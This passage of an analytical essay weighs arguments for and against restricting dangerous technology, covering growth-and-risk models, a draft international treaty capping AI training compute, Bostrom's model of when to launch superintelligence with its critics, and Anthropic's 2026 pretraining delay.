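Here *Ȧ* is the speed of technological progress. A higher speed means less time at each level, and so less total risk. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain whether progress is fast or slow, so going faster does no harm. Stopping is the worst choice because the hazard then stays above zero forever, which makes eventual catastrophe certain, as it is when a gap in protection never closes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare a halt to being sent back to 1924 again and again. The world of 1924 may have been safer than today's, but a civilization that kept repeating the past century would go through its nuclear standoffs each time.

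Their fuller model adds a planner who can give up consumption for safety. The hazard is proportional to *A*ᵅ*x*ᵝ, where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, and β > α > 0. Better technology raises the hazard if society sacrifices nothing, but lowers it if society holds consumption constant and spends all the gains on safety. The planner eventually lowers the hazard enough to make long-term survival possible, provided that the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. In an illustrative simulation with a present hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year, civilization has roughly a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

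This is a serious argument against a general halt, but three of its assumptions limit how far it tells against Bostrom.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all technologies together. They also give an example in which protection improves with time rather than with general progress, so faster progress outruns it and can reduce the chance of survival to zero. This could describe political institutions, since faster research does not necessarily make them learn faster.

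Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, which comes from remaining at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. They class Bostrom's urn as transition risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains that slowing down adds months of state risk but leaves the risk of each step forward unchanged. If every draw from the urn carries a fixed chance of disaster, neither slower nor faster drawing helps, but leaving the dangerous ball in the urn does.

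In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, treats the paper as a case against slowing down, but it quotes a passage saying that the safest rate can be finite because rapid experimentation may be disproportionately dangerous. Even if the safest rate is positive, it could be lower than the present rate.

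In the 2024 model, wealth helps because a planner sets policy by weighing consumption against survival for everyone. The semi-anarchic default condition has no such planner. In a forum discussion of the original draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that fear of conquest can drive states to build dangerous technology however rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could overturn their result. Their optimism about Type-2a vulnerabilities therefore depends partly on solving the coordination problem that worries Bostrom.

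The philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's model made consumption the source of risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, according to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. The 2024 model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the criticism does not apply to it.

#### Tabarrok's argument for drawing faster

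The writer Maxwell Tabarrok uses Bostrom's urn to argue for faster technological progress. Suppose the urn holds one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote. People who draw one ball at a time will get the black one first half the time, but if they draw both at once, they always have the antidote when they need it. He reasons that if every black ball has an antidote, drawing more balls at once raises the chance that the antidote arrives in time. Faster progress also shortens any gap between a danger and its antidote.

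He adds that a clumsy ban may also block technologies that would protect against the danger, and that people with peaceful purposes are the most likely to obey it. A ban on laser enrichment would restrain GE and Hitachi more than North Korea. He does not object to researchers choosing to avoid obviously dangerous work.

Tabarrok's argument is weakest in assuming that every black ball has an antidote. Bostrom's third premise denies this, and even an antidote that exists must be distributed before it protects anyone. A vaccine, for example, has to reach billions of people to counter a pathogen that may need to be released only once. Tabarrok can define an antidote as something cheap and powerful enough to cancel the danger if both arrive together, but then it is a very strong claim that every black ball has one. His point about clumsy bans still holds, and it counts more against broad restrictions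 than against narrow ones.

### An uneven comparison

Bostrom judges restriction by how well it would work in the real world, with leaks, rivals and political resistance, but he judges policing and global governance mainly by what they could do once they existed. He acknowledges that he says little about how hard they would be to achieve and "almost nothing" about their potential downsides. A perfectly enforced ban on a black-ball technology would also protect civilization, so a fair comparison must treat all the remedies as ideal or all of them as flawed.

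Bostrom replies that he offers no overall judgement. He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason, among others, to want stronger policing and governance. He writes that the downsides are already well known, and that his silence about them does not imply that they are weak. This answers critics who accuse him of simply recommending a global surveillance state, but it is less convincing where he discusses timing. Because a surveillance system might not be ready when a danger appeared, he considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggests that the risk might be worth accepting.

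The reply also doesn't answer the objection that policing and governance might fail even at preventing catastrophe. Tabarrok argues that a world state would want dangerous weapons in order to stay in power, and that governments don't always solve the problems they are able to solve. Many governments could stop subsidizing fossil fuels, for example, but don't. Bostrom concedes in his notes that either remedy could in theory make civilization more vulnerable, for instance if leaders with powerful surveillance took more foolish risks. He also thinks that stronger domestic surveillance without global governance could as easily worsen conflict between states as reduce it.

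Ćirković comes closest to putting restriction ahead of surveillance, since he wants people to identify the dangerous branches of technology and avoid developing them. Joy had put relinquishment first outright, though with intrusive inspections to enforce it. Both positions depend on recognizing the danger beforehand, whereas surveillance might stop an attack that uses a technology nobody foresaw. This is why Bostrom considers surveillance part of a general solution.

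In practice, Bostrom's order of priorities is closer to his critics' than his argument suggests. He thinks it might be prudent to begin with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, these include tracking key materials, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and asking funders to consider whether a finding would make bioterrorism easier. He warns that such measures would cover only some scenarios and might not last.

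## Applying the option to advanced AI

In an endnote to the 2019 paper, Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every intellectual task) as a real-world example of a Type-2a vulnerability. In unfavourable circumstances, the leading developer would have to choose between launching a system before it was safe and giving up its lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks. The note accompanies his example of the Manhattan Project and the 1 per cent risk of igniting the atmosphere. Bostrom also writes that greater caution by one actor may not help much with this type of vulnerability.

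An AI system that let individuals design a lethal pathogen would be a Type-1 vulnerability, even if it fell well short of superintelligence. The danger would come from the apocalyptic residual. If a company rushed out such a system to beat a rival, the same product might create both the misuse problem and the racing problem. Superintelligence could even be a Type-0 vulnerability, if well-coordinated developers launched it because they mistakenly believed it was safe. Ending the race would not remove that danger, but it would give researchers more time to find the mistake.

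### What a government could control

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and sit in large data centres that use a lot of power. Few companies can afford this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most advanced research. In these respects, AI resembles uranium enrichment more than easy nukes.

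The resemblance weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer would need only about 1/243 as much after five years. A single advance can also cause a large drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. If the trend continued for long enough, ordinary consumer computers would be enough to train a dangerous model, and restricting AI would be more like confiscating a common material such as glass.

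Limits on training also don't affect models that already exist. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and nobody can recall the copies. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so a dangerous model with public weights would be a Type-1 problem that inspecting large data centres could not solve.

The incentives to develop AI are also strong. AI already earns large profits, and governments expect it to bring military power, whereas scientists have little to gain from building mirror bacteria. Scher and colleagues think an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursued the goals its makers intended, might give its owner unrivalled economic and military strength.

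### A draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement that is a detailed example of selective restriction. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, but let people keep using existing models and developing specialized AI such as self-driving cars. The institute, a non-profit, considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

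The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could lawfully repeat that run under the draft. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so they set the limit low.

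To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the chips. The draft bans clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Officials would trace existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the monitored chips. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a cluster of 16 would take two years to reach the upper threshold but only a week to reach the lower one, so the chip limit would be much better at preventing large secret runs than medium-sized ones.

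Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid them here. If governments limited only computing power, AI would keep improving through better algorithms. At the threefold yearly rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. Limiting only algorithms would leave developers free to build larger data centres. The draft therefore prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that forbidden research had taken place.

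All of this depends on global governance. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore gives the two powers joint control of an executive council and aims to bring in every other state. Members would use export controls and sanctions against states that refused, and could also act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. This is global governance in Bostrom's sense, although it covers only one technology. The draft also needs some preventive policing, but much less than the high-tech panopticon, at least while dangerous training requires a large data centre.

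Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse its power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the present course to superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon, as they think it may. They also concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and propose working toward the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

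### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a very different view of delay. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases, so never building it would be fatal to everyone now alive.

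His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between world life expectancy and the median age. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes that everyone will have the yearly risk of death of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that a launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

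(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This means that 1 − *x* must be greater than 1/35, so *x* must be below 34/35, or about 97 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how much people value life centuries from now. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom's later models often discount future years by 3 per cent annually, so distant years count for almost nothing. Under his formula for discounted life-years, this lowers the limit for an immediate launch from 97 to about 44 per cent, or to 72 per cent if life afterwards is twice as good.

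#### Why he favours a short pause

Developers could also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Let *P* be the present chance that a launch would kill everyone, *r* the fraction by which safety work reduces that chance each year, and *m* a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes. Waiting another year lowers the chance of disaster by about *rP*, but a person has a chance of about *m*(1 − *P*) of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. Leaving aside a small correction, waiting is worthwhile as long as *rP* is larger than *m*(1 − *P*).

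Suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent and future years are not discounted. If safety work reduces the risk by only 1 per cent a year, launching at once is best under Bostrom's formula, because people would die during a delay that barely lowered the risk. At 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about nine years, and at 90 per cent it is less than two, because safety work soon removes most of the risk.

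Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it to speed up their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. A pause at that point improves safety more than an equal delay earlier. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, and in some it is worth hurrying towards AGI to reach this productive period sooner. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, he prefers that developers launch early when the results are good and wait when they are bad, rather than follow a fixed date.

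#### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. Many involve development moving elsewhere. It could go underground or to less scrupulous countries, or shift to the military if national security work is exempt. Parties to an international agreement might cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and a campaign could intensify competition by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance.

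Some of the dangers are political. Pausing too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. If warnings were ignored and no catastrophe followed, the people who gave them would lose credibility. Governments might adopt regulations that added paperwork without reducing the risk. AI companies might unite to marginalize safety researchers, and some campaigners might turn to violence. A recession could make people see the world as a struggle over limited resources.

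A pause could also make the world more dangerous. It would prolong exposure to threats that better AI might reduce, and enforcing it might require a totalitarian apparatus. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent, a narrower version of the stagnation Bostrom feared from general relinquishment.

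The likelihood of these failures depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead for precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any lead is now only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of militarization and of becoming permanent. A tightly enforced international ban might avoid militarization, but if it lasted too long, development could not continue anywhere else. He sees some promise in a more limited agreement, under which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle.

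### Objections to the calculation

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and he says his argument does not by itself support any particular policy. If future generations count too, extinction would mean losing far more than the lives of people now alive. Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays could then be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk.

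Bostrom had allowed for this change of perspective in the 2019 paper. In endnote 14, he suggests that technological dangers probably outweigh natural ones, provided that the world is not already losing value at a significant rate. He calls the alternative the "bleeding world hypothesis". It could be true for someone who cares a lot about existing people, because those people are dying of ageing and losing the chance of much better lives. The 2026 paper develops that case. It shows that a person's view of restriction may depend on whose losses they count, but it does not refute the vulnerable world hypothesis.

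The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice of whose losses to count. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom could say that he had only calculated what follows from one perspective. The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states openly, even in the subtitle, that he limits whose losses he counts, but he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical conclusion, and hurrying towards AGI is hard to justify if later generations matter.

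Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He expects the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. His expectation is a guess, but many people do care about what happens after they die, and Bostrom's model leaves such preferences out. Bostrom does allow for risk aversion, which lengthens the recommended waits without changing the general pattern.

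Häggström's most important objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, whereas a developer who launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. Häggström thinks requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. Bostrom's analysis makes the problem worse, since he finds that the old, sick and poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable should.

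The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It uses a constant 2.5 per cent annual chance of death for everyone, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years. The actual toll of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people's deaths are still decades away. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and safety work reduces it by 20 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of about seven years. Using the actual death rate increases the wait to about twelve years.

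Scher and colleagues disagree with Bostrom about when to halt AI development. They want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would be much more invasive. They also doubt that early AGI would be trustworthy enough to help with safety research. Bostrom's late pause, by contrast, assumes that developers can safely contain and study the finished system. It also assumes that they have time to wait, which is doubtful in a close race.

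### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provided a small test of restraint by a single developer. Its chief executive announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial because, he wrote, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

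The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably much smaller than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models a median delay of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The figure leaves out the benefit of better security and alignment, which was the reason for waiting.

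Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if it kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

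Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain a year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate and compares Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour near a cliff in thick fog. Lifland is more favourable and considers the wait useful practice. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and because that is far longer than the American lead over China, it would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

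Many people in the industry agree that companies cannot slow down enough on their own. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September. Competition law is one obstacle to a joint slowdown, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate.

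Governments have taken some early steps. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. These steps resemble the transparency and confidence-building measures that Scher and colleagues would start with, but they fall far short of countries inspecting each other's data centres.
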